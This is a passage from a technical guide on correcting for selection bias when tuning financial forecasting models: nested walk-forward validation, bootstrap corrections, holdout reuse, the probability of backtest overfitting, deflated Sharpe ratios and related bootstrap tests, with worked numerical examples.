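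When many configurations are nearly equal, it is normal for the outer blocks to select different ones. To see whether the choice matters, the researcher can refit the three winning configurations on the same days and count how often their forecasts agree in the last outer block. This doesn't require knowing whether the forecasts were right. If they agree on 95% of days, the choice hardly matters. If they agree on only 60%, the search is switching between quite different models, and averaging them or keeping a default may be safer. A researcher who does either should run the new routine through the same nested evaluation and report that this was a second attempt.

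A steady trend in the chosen hyperparameters, such as a longer look-back in each successive block, could mean that the market is changing. It could also come from the growing training set, because more data can support more complex models, and four blocks are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

### Cheaper alternatives

Nested validation isn't the only honest method. The table compares it with three cheaper ones on the running example.

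| Method | Fits | Days scored | Standard error | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested walk-forward | 1,204 | 500 | 2.2 points | The search, repeated every 125 days |
| Hyperparameters frozen at day 750 | 304 | 500 | 2.2 points | One configuration, refitted every 125 days |
| One final test period | 101 | 250 | 3.2 points | One model, fitted on days 1–1,000 |
| Bootstrap correction | 100 | 250, reused | Roughly 3 points | The search, under the conditions of the validation year |

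The simplest method is to use the single test period from the start of the running example. This evaluates one model on one year, so it gives little information about how much the result depends on the year or on chance in that particular search.

To freeze the hyperparameters, the researcher runs only the first of the four searches, selecting a configuration on days 1–750, and then only refits it as the walk-forward continues. This gives the same 500 test days as nesting, and the result is easier to explain because it belongs to one fixed configuration. The disadvantage is that the later data can't inform the selection. If the researcher intends to tune again before trading, the frozen result describes a different procedure. The estimate is also honest only if the selection stops at day 750. Freezing a configuration chosen on all 1,250 days is the shortcut that Cawley and Talbot found to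 be biased.

### Correcting the winner's score with the bootstrap

Tsamardinos and his co-authors proposed a correction that needs no further model fits and no separate test period. It uses the stored validation forecasts of every configuration. For the holdout in the running example, these form a table with one row for each of the 250 days and one column for each of the 100 configurations.

1. Draw 250 days at random from the 250 validation days, with replacement. Some days appear several times, and on average about 92 don't appear at all.
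2. Find the configuration with the best hit rate on the drawn days.
3. Calculate that configuration's hit rate on the days that were not drawn.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and average the results of step 3.

If the days are independent, a configuration that wins through luck on the drawn days is not expected to be lucky on the others. With 100 equally good configurations whose scores have a correlation of 0.68, the correction would lower the winner's score by about 4.5 percentage points on average, from 56.8% to around 52%. The correction tends to be slightly too large, because each repeat uses only about 158 different days to select a configuration, which makes the selection somewhat worse than in the real search.

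Tsamardinos and colleagues tested the bootstrap method in simulations with 20 to 1,000 cases and 50 to 2,000 configurations. The winning configuration's uncorrected accuracy estimate was up to 17 percentage points too high. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased, and the bootstrap estimate was more pessimistic by 1.3 points on average and by at most 3.4 points, with 20 cases. On nine real datasets, with a grid of 610 configurations, both methods had little bias.

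They also tested an older correction by Tibshirani and Tibshirani, which compares the winner with the best configuration in each fold. In the earlier five-fold example with different tree depths, the best scores in the five folds average 53.0%, and the overall winner averages 52.7%. Subtracting the 0.3-point difference from the winner's score gives 52.4%. In the simulations, the method corrected too little with 20 or 40 cases and too much with 60 or more. A short calculation suggests why. The score on one of K equal folds is √K times as noisy as the average over all of them, so if no configuration has skill, the best score per fold is inflated √K times as much. The correction is then √K − 1 times the true bias, which is 1.2 times for five folds and 2.2 times for ten.

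Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in a preprint of the bootstrap paper, advised practitioners to give up nested cross-validation and use the computing time to repeat ordinary cross-validation with different folds, which usually led to better models for the same number of fits. That is reasonable advice for data without a time order, but there are two objections to following it for prices.

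The first problem is that the method draws single rows, which are not independent when labels span 20 days. It therefore has the same weakness as shuffled folds. A configuration that was lucky on the drawn days will also be lucky on the days between them, so the correction is too small. Drawing whole blocks of days would reduce the problem, and it is much smaller with next-day labels.

The second, more serious objection is that all the days come from the validation period, so the corrected score is still too high if the whole year was easy to predict. *Just Add Data*, which describes modelling software that uses the method, says the method removes the need for an external test set provided that new data have the same distribution as the training data. A price forecaster can't assume this. Li therefore wants the final check to come from a later period that wasn't used for selection. The bootstrap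 correction is still useful before that check, as a way to find out, with little computation, whether a 56.8% winner is worth testing.

### Looking at the test period more than once

Suppose a researcher gets a disappointing test accuracy of 51.2%, adds a new input, repeats the search and tests again, continuing until the tenth version reaches 55%. The researcher ran each inner search properly but has now chosen among ten test scores, so the best one is inflated in the same way as the best validation score. If the versions are independent and have no skill, the inflation averages 4.9 points.

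Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, distinguish testing a fixed list of versions from choosing each new version based on earlier test results. A researcher who writes down all ten versions before seeing any test result can easily allow for the number of tries. Doing so is much harder in the second case, of which they give hyperparameter tuning as a prominent example.

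Using test results to combine forecasts can inflate measured accuracy more than using them to pick the best forecast. If 100 forecasts are made by coin flips and scored on the same 250 test days, the best will have a hit rate of about 58%. If every forecast that scored below 50% is then reversed and all 100 vote on each day, the majority vote will be right on about 69% of the test days but only 50% of any later days. A researcher who keeps every change that improved the test score and drops every change that lowered it is doing something similar.

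Dwork and colleagues designed Thresholdout, a mechanism that lets researchers reuse a holdout set. The researchers never see the holdout data directly and can only submit models to be checked against it.

1. The software compares the model's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the software adds random noise, it returns only the training score. The researcher learns nothing except that the model did not overfit noticeably.
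3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise and the limited answers keep the researcher from learning the peculiarities of the holdout. In theory, the number of models tested can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, and the number that overfit can grow almost with its square. For a 250-day holdout, the square is 62,500, which seems large.

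The constants in the theorem make it useless at this scale, however. Suppose the researcher submits 100 models, wants every answer to be within five percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, and accepts a budget of one. By the paper's formula, the holdout must then have at least

1,536 × ln(4 × 100/0.05)/0.05² ≈ 5.5 million

independent days, or about 22,000 years of trading. For 100 models fixed in advance, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives about 1,660 days. The paper prefers simple constants to tight ones, so the mechanism may well work with far less data than the theorem requires, but for 250 days it guarantees nothing.

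Price models would also use up the budget quickly, because nearly every submission would count as overfitting. With a five-point tolerance the threshold is 3.75 points, and boosted trees can easily have a hit rate of 60% on the training days and 51% on later ones.

The same paper also has a more practical result. If the researcher has learned only k yes-or-no answers from the test period, there are at most 2^k possible sets of answers, and each leads to one choice of what to test next. The chance of a misleading result on the next test is therefore at most 2^k times what it would be on fresh data. This bound holds for any distribution of the data, including dependent and changing prices.

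For example, the researcher could set a pass mark that a model without skill reaches only 1% of the time, which on 250 days is a hit rate of about 57.4%. If the researcher sees only whether each model passed, then after three earlier tests the chance of a false pass on the fourth is at most 8%. Exact hit rates reveal much more than a pass or fail result, and charts of the daily profits reveal more still. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a holdout that returns only yes or no and is intended to confirm findings from separate exploration data before publication.

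The drawback of this protection is that hardly any real model of daily returns would reach the 57.4% pass mark. Anyone who has already looked at the test period several times can still report how many times they looked and wait for new data. After another year of trading, days 1,251–1,500 can serve as a fresh test period.

### Does nesting starve a small sample?

The main objection to nested validation is that it divides a short history too many times. In the example, the first inner models train on 375 days, while the final model trains on 1,250. Small training sets favour simple models, as in the earlier example with one and three coefficients. The early searches may therefore pick simpler configurations than the final search, so the nested estimate may describe a weaker procedure than the one the researcher will use.

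The outer models also have less training data than the final one, about 940 days on average instead of 1,250. By Schnaubelt's approximation, estimating three coefficients lowers R² by about 0.32 percentage points with 940 days and 0.24 with 1,250. The difference corresponds to about 0.3 points of hit rate, which is small compared with a standard error of 2.2 points or a selection bias of four points.

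The objection is stronger for the choice of configuration than for the estimate. But nesting doesn't take data away from the final model, because the last search and refit use all 1,250 days. Only the evaluation uses less data. Li suggests reporting each outer block's result next to its training size, instead of a single average, so that readers can see whether performance is still improving as the history grows. With blocks of 125 days, though, noise would hide any improvement in a price series.

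The objection holds for much shorter histories. With 300 days, a nested walk-forward might leave 150 for the outer evaluation, which gives a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, and its first inner models might train on fewer than 100. The bootstrap correction makes better use of so few days if the researcher is willing to assume a stable market. The researcher can also skip the search and fix a configuration in advance. An ordinary walk-forward test then needs no inner blocks and leaves more of the history for evaluation.

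## How can a result be corrected for the number of configurations tried?

A researcher with no unused days left to test on can still check whether the best configuration's score is higher than luck alone would produce over the whole search. The corrections require no new model fits, but they do require a record of the search, either the daily results of every configuration or at least the number of configurations tried.

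### The probability of backtest overfitting

*The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO), the chance that the configuration with the best in-sample result performs below the median of all configurations out of sample. "In-sample" here refers to the days used to choose a configuration, not the days used to fit it. If choosing by past results were no better than choosing at random, the PBO would average about 50%.

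They estimate it by combinatorially symmetric cross-validation. Unlike combinatorial purged cross-validation, this procedure only rearranges results that the researcher already has.

1. Build a table with one row for each day and one column for each of the N configurations tried. Each cell holds the profit, loss or hit of that configuration on that day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number S of equal, consecutive blocks.
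3. Take half of the blocks as the in-sample half. The other blocks form the out-of-sample half.
4. Find the configuration with the best in-sample score and record its out-of-sample rank r, counting from 1 for the worst to N for the best.
5. Convert the rank to ω = r/(N + 1) and then to the logit ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative when the rank is below the median.
6. Repeat this for every possible choice of S/2 blocks. The PBO is the share of splits with a negative logit.

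In an invented example, three configurations are tested on 1,000 days, split into four blocks of 250. The table shows how many days each configuration got right.

| Configuration | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 142 | 124 | 126 | 128 | 520 |
| Y | 133 | 132 | 131 | 134 | 530 |
| Z | 122 | 130 | 138 | 120 | 510 |

There are six ways to choose two of the four blocks.

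| In-sample half | Winner | Winner's days right in the other half | Out-of-sample rank | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | X, 266 | 254 | 1 | −1.10 |
| A and C | X, 268 | 252 | 2 | 0 |
| A and D | X, 270 | 250 | 1 | −1.10 |
| B and C | Z, 268 | 242 | 1 | −1.10 |
| B and D | Y, 266 | 264 | 2 | 0 |
| C and D | Y, 265 | 265 | 2 | 0 |

The winner comes last out of sample in three of the six splits, so the PBO is 50%. In the other three it is exactly at the median. Counting those splits as failures too would raise the PBO to 100%, so three configurations are too few for a useful estimate. Bailey and his co-authors recommend many more than ten configurations if it matters whether the PBO is below 10%.

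They consider S = 16 reasonable in most cases. With four years of daily data, each block then covers about three months, and there are 12,870 ways to choose eight of the 16 blocks (the paper misprints this as 12,780).

In one example, the winning configurations all had in-sample Sharpe ratios between 1 and 3, but about 78% of their out-of-sample Sharpe ratios were negative. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) was 74%. For a real investment strategy, the PBO was about 4%, and only 3% of the out-of-sample results were losses.

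They also tried 8,800 settings of a rule that trades on certain days of the month. On 1,000 prices from a random walk, where no such pattern exists, the best setting had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test that ignored the search gave a probability below 1% that the true ratio was negative, but the PBO was 55%. When they added a real monthly pattern to a random series, the best Sharpe ratio rose only to 1.54, but the PBO fell to 13%.

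### What complementary halves do to the scores

In the small example, configuration X is right on 520 days. If 270 of them fall in one half, the other half has 250. Because the total is fixed, each additional hit in one half means one fewer in the other, whether or not the configuration has any skill.

This makes one of the procedure's standard plots hard to interpret. Bailey and colleagues plot the winner's out-of-sample Sharpe ratio against its in-sample one, with one point for each split, and expect a falling line in most practical cases. They attribute this to an overfitted model adapting so closely to past noise that it is unfit for future signals. But if the same configuration wins many of the splits, the line falls even without this effect, because the two halves of each split are complementary. The slope is therefore poor evidence that a better backtest leads to worse future results.

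Simulations in an earlier paper by the same four authors, *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014), support this reading. They generated random walks and picked the one with the best first half. Its second half averaged a Sharpe ratio of zero, with no relation to the first. When they shifted every series to have the same overall mean, the series with the best first half lost money in the second. They argue that a similar reversal can occur in real markets, for example when too many traders crowd into one opportunity.

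The example in CRAN's *Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, which documents an R package, uses the same shift. It generates 100 random series, shifts them all to the same mean, and gets a PBO of 100%, because the series that performs best in one half of the data must then be among the worst in the other half. Without the shift, the PBO of random series would average about 50%.

On a single price history, though, the PBO can be far from its average. Suppose two configurations are equally good, and one leads by D standard errors on the full record. Each half of the record contains half of that lead, plus or minus an amount that varies between splits. The in-sample winner loses out of sample when this amount is larger than half the lead. The share of splits where that happens is roughly the two-sided p-value of D, the chance of a lead at least this large if neither configuration is better.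 This p-value is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so the PBO could just as easily be 5% as 95%. The PBO should vary less with a grid of 100 configurations, but probably not much less if they are very similar.

Bailey and colleagues calculate that the standard error of the PBO is below half a percentage point with S = 16 blocks. The calculation assumes that the 12,870 splits are independent, but they all come from the same 16 blocks. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) makes this objection and adds that the overlap undermines hypothesis tests on the results.

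The estimate also depends on reporting the trials honestly. Bailey and colleagues warn that hiding trials makes the PBO too low. For example, if the missing configurations did well for a while and then failed, the remaining winners look more consistent than those from the full search. Padding the list with 100 very poor configurations has a similar effect, because they lower the median and almost any winner will then beat it.

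Even with a complete list, the PBO only describes the choice between configurations. It can be high when all 100 are profitable and nearly equal, even though any of them would be acceptable, and it is zero when all 100 lose money but one always loses least. Bailey and colleagues also advise against searching for the configuration or grid with the lowest PBO, because that would overfit the PBO.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

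A forecaster who trades on the forecasts usually reports a Sharpe ratio. *Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) points out that this is a t-statistic up to scaling, so picking the highest of many Sharpe ratios inflates it, just as picking the highest of many hit rates does. If a strategy has no skill, its annualised Sharpe ratio estimated from y years of data has a standard error of about 1/√y.

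Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this selection and for returns that are not normally distributed. They compare the winner with SR₀, the Sharpe ratio that the best of N independent trials without skill would reach on average:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))].

V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577), and e is about 2.718. A standard normal draw stays below z(p) with probability p. For 100 trials:

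1. z(1 − 1/100) = z(0.99) = 2.33.
2. z(1 − 1/271.8) = z(0.9963) = 2.68.
3. The bracket is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53, very close to the exact value of 2.51.
4. On one year of data, √V is about 1, so the best of 100 worthless strategies has an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 2.53. On four years, √V is 0.5 and the figure falls to 1.27.

The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1) × SR²/4)),

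where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, T is the number of days, and SR and SR₀ are now daily ratios. The skewness g₃ is negative if large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis g₄ is above 3 if extreme days are more common than under a normal distribution. Both then make the denominator larger, so the same lead over SR₀ counts for less.

Suppose the winning configuration has an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.8 on the 250 validation days, with a skewness of −0.5 and a kurtosis of 6. Its daily ratio is 0.114, and SR₀ is 0.160. The formula gives a DSR of 0.24. With SR₀ set to zero, as if the researcher had tried only this configuration, the formula would give 0.96.

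Users often require a deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) of at least 0.95. This is stricter than an ordinary 5% test, because the formula adds the uncertainty of a single Sharpe ratio to the expected best one, and the best of 100 varies less than a single one. With 100 independent trials on one year of data, a DSR of 0.95 requires an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 4.2, while a 5% test requires 3.3. The best of 100 worthless strategies would reach 4.2 only about 0.15% of the time.

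The result also depends on how the researcher obtains V. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) calculates it from the number of days, because most of its recorded trials produced measures other than Sharpe ratios. With 545 trials and 139 test days, its SR₀ is 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 annualized, and every strategy in the study falls well below that. *What survives honest evaluation* (2026) instead uses the variance of the recorded Sharpe ratios, which is smaller if the trials resemble each other.

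The difference can be very large. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) searched 901 versions of a rule that bets on the gap between two share prices closing. The best had an annualised Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a DSR of 0.423, so luck could easily explain its performance. If V had been calculated from the number of days, a DSR that high would have required more than a century of data. The study's V must therefore reflect how similar the 901 versions were.

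### The minimum backtest length

Bailey and colleagues turned the same formula around in 2014 to find how many years of data a search needs. If K is the bracket in the formula for SR₀, the best of N worthless strategies has an average Sharpe ratio of K/√y after y years. Setting this equal to a target and solving for y gives

minimum backtest length = (K/target)² < 2 ln N/target².

For 100 independent configurations and a target Sharpe ratio of 1, the minimum backtest length is 2.53² = 6.4 years, and the simpler upper limit is 9.2 years. With five years of data, Bailey and colleagues allow at most 45 independent configurations. With the single validation year of the running example, the best of four configurations with no skill is expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of about 1.

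They call this length necessary but not sufficient. At the minimum length, the best of the worthless strategies tried still reaches the target on average, so a winner that only just reaches it may be worthless too.

The minimum track record length sounds similar but does not account for the number of configurations tried. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026) explain in *Equity Strategy Backtesting* that it depends only on one strategy's own returns. For normally distributed returns and an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1, it takes about 2.7 years to show at 95% confidence that the true ratio is positive. The winner of a grid search would need a much longer record, because this figure assumes the strategy was fixed in advance.

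### Bootstrap tests against a benchmark forecast

Many forecasting studies report errors instead of profits and compare them with a simple benchmark, such as a random walk. In 2000, Halbert White published the Reality Check, which tests whether the best of many models really beats the benchmark. Its null hypothesis is that no model has a lower expected loss than the benchmark, where the loss is any daily measure of error.

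1. For every day and every configuration, subtract the configuration's loss from the benchmark's. A positive difference means that the configuration did better.
2. Average each configuration's differences over the n days. The test statistic is the largest average times √n.
3. Build an artificial history of n days by joining randomly chosen stretches of consecutive days. Keep the results of all configurations for the same day together.
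4. Subtract each configuration's original average from its artificial results, so that none has a real advantage, and compute the largest average times √n again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial histories with a statistic at least as large as the original one.

Drawing stretches of days instead of single days preserves the dependence between neighbouring days, which matters when labels overlap. *4Cast Lab* (2026), an open-source program for building forecasting models, draws stretches of random length and sets their average length with an automatic rule.

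In the running example, the benchmark could be a coin flip, with a loss of one half each day. From the earlier calculations, the winner's 56.8% would have a p-value of about 0.84 if the 100 configurations were independent, and a little over 0.2 if their scores had a correlation of 0.68. The researcher doesn't have to estimate this correlation, because step 3 preserves it in every artificial history.

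Bad configurations in the list can raise the Reality Check's p-value for a good one. Step 4 gives even a bad configuration an average of zero, so if its daily results vary widely, it often produces the largest value in the artificial histories. Peter Hansen's 2005 test for superior predictive ability makes two changes. It divides each average by its standard error, so that volatile configurations no longer dominate. It also lets configurations that did much worse than the benchmark keep their poor averages, so that they hardly affect the result. With 250 days, "much worse" means more than about 1.85 standard errors below the benchmark.

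Both tests only show whether at least one configuration beats the benchmark. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) explains that a stepwise version by Romano and Wolf, also from 2005, identifies every configuration that does, while limiting the chance of even one false claim.

The model confidence set needs no benchmark. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) describes a procedure in which the researcher tests whether all the models have the same expected loss, removes the worst if they don't, and repeats this until the test detects no difference between those that remain. The remaining set contains the best model with a chosen level of confidence.

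*Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* (2026) applies this to daily forecasts of large losses, using 5,000 artificial histories. At each step it compares every pair of models and uses the largest difference, measured in standard errors. It reports a 90% set and a 75% set, which is smaller because the researcher accepts a greater risk of removing the best model.

For daily returns, the set usually contains most of the grid, because noise hides the small differences between configurations. A set this large is still worth reporting, because it shows that the data aren't enough to rank the configurations.

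### Forecast errors and trading returns

The Reality Check, Hansen's test and the model confidence set suit forecast errors, which give one loss per day and can be averaged. They also work for hit rates and the daily profits of trading rules. The deflated Sharpe ratio applies only to trading returns, and the PBO works for any score that the researcher can calculate on part of the data.

| Method | What it needs | What it tests or measures |
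|---|---|---|
| PBO | Daily results of all configurations | How often the in-sample winner falls below the median |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | The winner's returns, the number of trials and their variance | Whether the winner beats the expected best of N worthless trials |
| Reality Check, Hansen's test | Daily losses of all configurations and a benchmark | Whether any configuration beats the benchmark |
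| Model confidence set | Daily losses of all configurations | Which configurations could be the best |

A forecaster who has stored the daily results of every configuration in the grid will usually learn most from Hansen's test, because it accounts for the correlation between configurations without requiring a separate estimate of it. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the practical choice for a reader checking someone else's backtest who knows only the number of trials.

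Santoni and colleagues tested several corrections in simulated markets where they knew which strategies had skill. The deflated Sharpe ratio ranked a skilled strategy above an unskilled one 98.8% of the time. A score combining it with four other checks, including the PBO and Hansen's test, did so 98.9% of the time. On previously unused real market data, the combined score had no significant relation to later performance (rank correlation 0.013). The researchers think few of those strategies had any real advantage left to detect. All three work for Minerva, whose trading platform uses the score, so they had little reason to publicise this result.

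### Counting the trials

The number of trials is usually larger than the size of the last grid. A researcher who tries 100 configurations on each of ten sets of inputs has run 1,000 trials, even if only the last grid is reported. Other forecast horizons, abandoned models and earlier versions of the code also count as trials if the researcher would have reported them had they worked.

A rough count of the configurations is enough because SR₀ grows slowly with N. On one year of data, doubling the count from 100 to 200 raises SR₀ only from 2.53 to 2.76. Reporting the winner as if it were the only trial is the serious error, because it lowers SR₀ to zero. Bailey and colleagues compare this to an old fraud in which an adviser emails opposite market forecasts to two halves of a mailing list, then keeps writing only to the people who received the correct one. The adviser repeats this until a few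 people have seen only correct forecasts.

Keeping a complete record of trials is easiest when software does it. In *What survives honest evaluation*, language models propose trading strategies and a single program evaluates all of them, so none can be missing from the record. *QuantCortex* (2026), which audits financial backtests, reports ordinary results and intervals when the history of trials is incomplete, and states that they apply only to the strategies in the study. A researcher who can't reconstruct the number of configurations tried could also report how large that number would have to be to make the result unconvincing.

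Correlated configurations count as fewer trials, and there are several ways to estimate how many fewer. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* uses

effective number = N²/(sum of all squared correlations),

where the sum covers every entry of the N × N correlation matrix, including the ones on its diagonal. If 100 configurations all have a correlation of 0.68 with each other, the sum is 100 + 9,900 × 0.68² = 4,678, and the effective number is 10,000/4,678 = 2.1. Another common formula, N/(1 + (N − 1) × average correlation), gives 1.5.

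Both are far too low to correct the winning configuration's score, because such a grid inflates the best hit rate about as much as eight independent configurations would. The formulas measure how much variation the configurations share, but the inflation depends on the variation they don't share.

The researcher can also accidentally discount for similarity twice. A V calculated from the recorded Sharpe ratios is already smaller when configurations are similar, so also reducing N makes SR₀ too low. With equal correlations of 0.68, the recorded V and the full N of 100 give an SR₀ of about 1.43 on one year of data, which is the correct average inflation. Replacing N with 2 lowers it to about 0.3. The safest approach is to resample whole days, as the Reality Check does, or to use the full N with a V calculated from the number of days and accept that the result is too strict.

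### Automated searches that never stop

All of these corrections assume the search has ended. Programs built on language models can now propose, test and revise trading rules continuously, and may stop as soon as a result looks good. An ordinary 5% test then does not protect against false positives, because each look at the results adds another chance of one.

Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet*, use a test that remains valid whenever the researcher stops. It treats evidence as the winnings of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets on the trading rule every day:

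winnings after t days = (1 + λ × Y₁) × (1 + λ × Y₂) × … × (1 + λ × Yₜ).

Y is the rule's daily return after costs, rescaled and limited to the range from −1 to 1, and λ is the fraction bet. If the rule has no advantage, the winnings don't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that they ever reach 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone looks.

To test many rules, the researcher gives each one a share of a fixed budget before its test begins. A rule with share π passes when its winnings reach 1/(0.05 × π), which is 480 for each of 24 equal shares. As long as the shares ever given out total at most one, the chance of passing any worthless rule stays below 5%. This holds even if the rules are correlated or the program generates new ones based on earlier results. But only returns from after a rule's registration count, even a small change makes it a new rule,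 and dropping a rule doesn't free its share.

Benhamou and colleagues simulated 3,000 market histories in which none of 24 calendar-based rules had an advantage. Repeated 5% tests passed at least one rule in 94.5% of the histories, while the budgeted test passed none. In a second experiment, a program registered new rules chosen for their past performance, although their future returns were random. The budgeted test passed a false rule in 1.77% of 3,000 searches, compared with 18.4% when every rule had a threshold of 20 regardless of how many rules there were.

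This protection makes the test slow. In a simulation where the target rule earned 14.4% a year before costs, the test detected it 70% of the time, typically after 2,327 trading days, or more than nine years. It never detected a rule that earned 4.8%. On real prices from January 2015 to May 2026, none of the 24 rules passed, and the highest winnings were 1.93 units.

For a configuration with a true hit rate of 52%, scored +1 for a correct forecast and −1 for a wrong one, the best bet is 4% a day. The logarithm of the winnings then grows by 0.0008 a day on average. At that rate, it would take about 3,700 trading days, or 15 years, to reach 20 units, and about 38 years to reach the threshold of 2,000 for a grid of 100 configurations. A rule that passes may already have lost its advantage, because the test still counts its old successes. Benhamou and colleagues therefore recommend a separate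 check of recent performance before trading.

Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar*, builds the deflated Sharpe ratio's threshold, SR₀, into the search. After each trial, the program recalculates SR₀ from the number of trials so far and the variance of their Sharpe ratios, and it accepts a strategy only if its Sharpe ratio exceeds SR₀.

Adding mediocre strategies to a search can lower this threshold. A new trial with an average score reduces √V by a fraction of about 1/(2N), but it raises the other factor by only about 1/(2N × ln N). After 100 trials, one more average trial lowers the threshold by about 0.4%. On an ordinary grid, adding 50 near-copies of an average configuration to 50 distinct ones lowers the calculated SR₀ by about a fifth, even though the original 50 are just as likely as before to produce a lucky result.

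Gençay proposes a minimum value for V and a threshold that can never fall. In a stress test that added 30 near-average strategies, the threshold fell by a median of 0.18 in annualised Sharpe ratio without either defence, by 0.05 with the minimum V, and not at all with the second defence. The program also always uses the full number of trials. Using an effective number of trials would make the problem worse, because near-copies would reduce both that number and V.

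Gençay ran 53 searches of up to 100 strategies each, using the language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. All 16 searches without the threshold returned a strategy, while 36 of the 37 with it certified none. On later data, the 95% interval for the Sharpe ratio included zero for every selected strategy, even the one that passed the threshold. In one set of runs, the program stopped searching once the threshold had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. These runs ended after eight or nine trials, about a twelfth of the usual number, and also certified nothing.

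These results are consistent with a market that has no profitable patterns, but the threshold may also have rejected strategies with a real advantage. The intervals typically extended 0.9 on either side of the estimate, so a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would be hard to distinguish from a worthless one. Gençay also didn't plant a profitable pattern in the data, so the experiment can't show how often the method would miss one.

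## How do published price-forecasting studies select and report their models?

A researcher can run a sound grid search and still publish a misleading result. What the model forecasts and which benchmark it must outperform matter as much as the search.

### Why a high R² on prices shows no skill

Many studies forecast tomorrow's price instead of tomorrow's return. Prices rarely move far in a day, so a forecast that repeats today's price has a small error. Forecasters call this the naive, persistence or random-walk forecast.

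Suppose a price changes every day by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, independent of everything that came before. Nobody can forecast the next change, yet the naive forecast has an excellent R² over 250 test days:

1. Its error on each day is that day's change, so its mean squared error is 1.
2. The price wanders. Over n days, its average squared distance from its own mean is about n/6, or 41.7 for 250 days.
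3. R² is therefore about 1 − 1/41.7, or 97.6%.

Over 1,250 days, the same forecast would have an R² of about 99.5% with no more skill than before. It is so high because R² on prices uses the test period's average price as its benchmark, and a price can stay far from that average for months.

Scoring on price levels also distorts a grid search. Suppose a model forecasts the next price as the average of the last k prices, and k is the only hyperparameter. On the random walk, its mean squared error is (k + 1)(2k + 1)/(6k).

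| Prices averaged (k) | Mean squared error | R² on price levels | R² against the last price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 97.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 97.0% | −25% |
| 5 | 2.20 | 94.7% | −120% |
| 10 | 3.85 | 90.8% | −285% |
| 20 | 7.18 | 82.8% | −618% |

The search picks k = 1, which copies the last price. None of the five configurations can predict whether the price will rise, although their scores differ clearly enough to make the choice look well supported. Real skill would barely change the scores, since a model of returns with a 52% hit rate lowers the squared error by about 0.4%, which would raise the R² on price levels from 97.60% to 97.61%.

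Modelling price levels also biases the search towards penalties that are too weak, because a strong penalty pulls the weight on the last price below 1 and causes large errors. In a model of returns, a strong penalty pulls the forecast towards zero, which is usually close to the best forecast available.

The choice of inputs raises a related problem. Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2002), in *Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics?*, showed that slow-moving series can appear to predict returns when they don't, and that searching through many candidate inputs makes this worse.

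Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, identify three common practices that can make forecasts of the S&P 500's closing level look more accurate than they are. Some researchers leave out the naive forecast. Some smooth the test prices before comparing them with the forecasts, so the reported error measures the distance to a series that nobody can trade. Others train the same network many times from different random starting values and report the best run, which with 30 runs is on average about two standard deviations better than a typical one. Sitaula and Opitz warn that together these practices can make a forecast no better than the naive one appear to cut the error by 30% to 40%.

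### Four protocols

Four studies show how much tuning and testing vary. *Long-term stock index forecasting based on text mining of regulatory disclosures* (Feuerriegel and Gordon, 2018) forecasts three European stock indices from company announcements. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (Pollok, 2022) forecasts how much individual US shares will fluctuate the next day. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (Singh, Ogunfunmi and Das, 2026) forecasts US government bond yields. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski, 2026) tests whether news improves volatility forecasts for 11 US shares.

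The two volatility studies use a benchmark called HAR, a linear regression on recent volatility measured over several horizons, such as the last day, week and month.

| Study | Data | Choice of hyperparameters | Test | Benchmark | Trials disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feuerriegel and Gordon | 260 monthly or 1,087 weekly index levels | Grid search by expanding walk-forward validation over 10 parts of the first 60% | Last 40% | Models using past index levels | 63 text-based models |
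| Pollok | 1,078 companies, daily, 1993–2019 | Nested cross-validation within 250-day windows | The next day, moving forward daily | HAR | Some variants, in footnotes |
| Singh and colleagues | Six bond yields, daily, 47 years | Cross-validation on the first window of each of nine periods | The next 15 days, moving forward by 5 | Naive forecast, ARIMA | About 50 model versions |
| Lis and colleagues | 11 shares, daily, 2000–2022 | Grids of 25, 27 or 108 configurations on the first 252 observations | Five consecutive blocks | Naive forecast, HAR | 11 models, with full grids |

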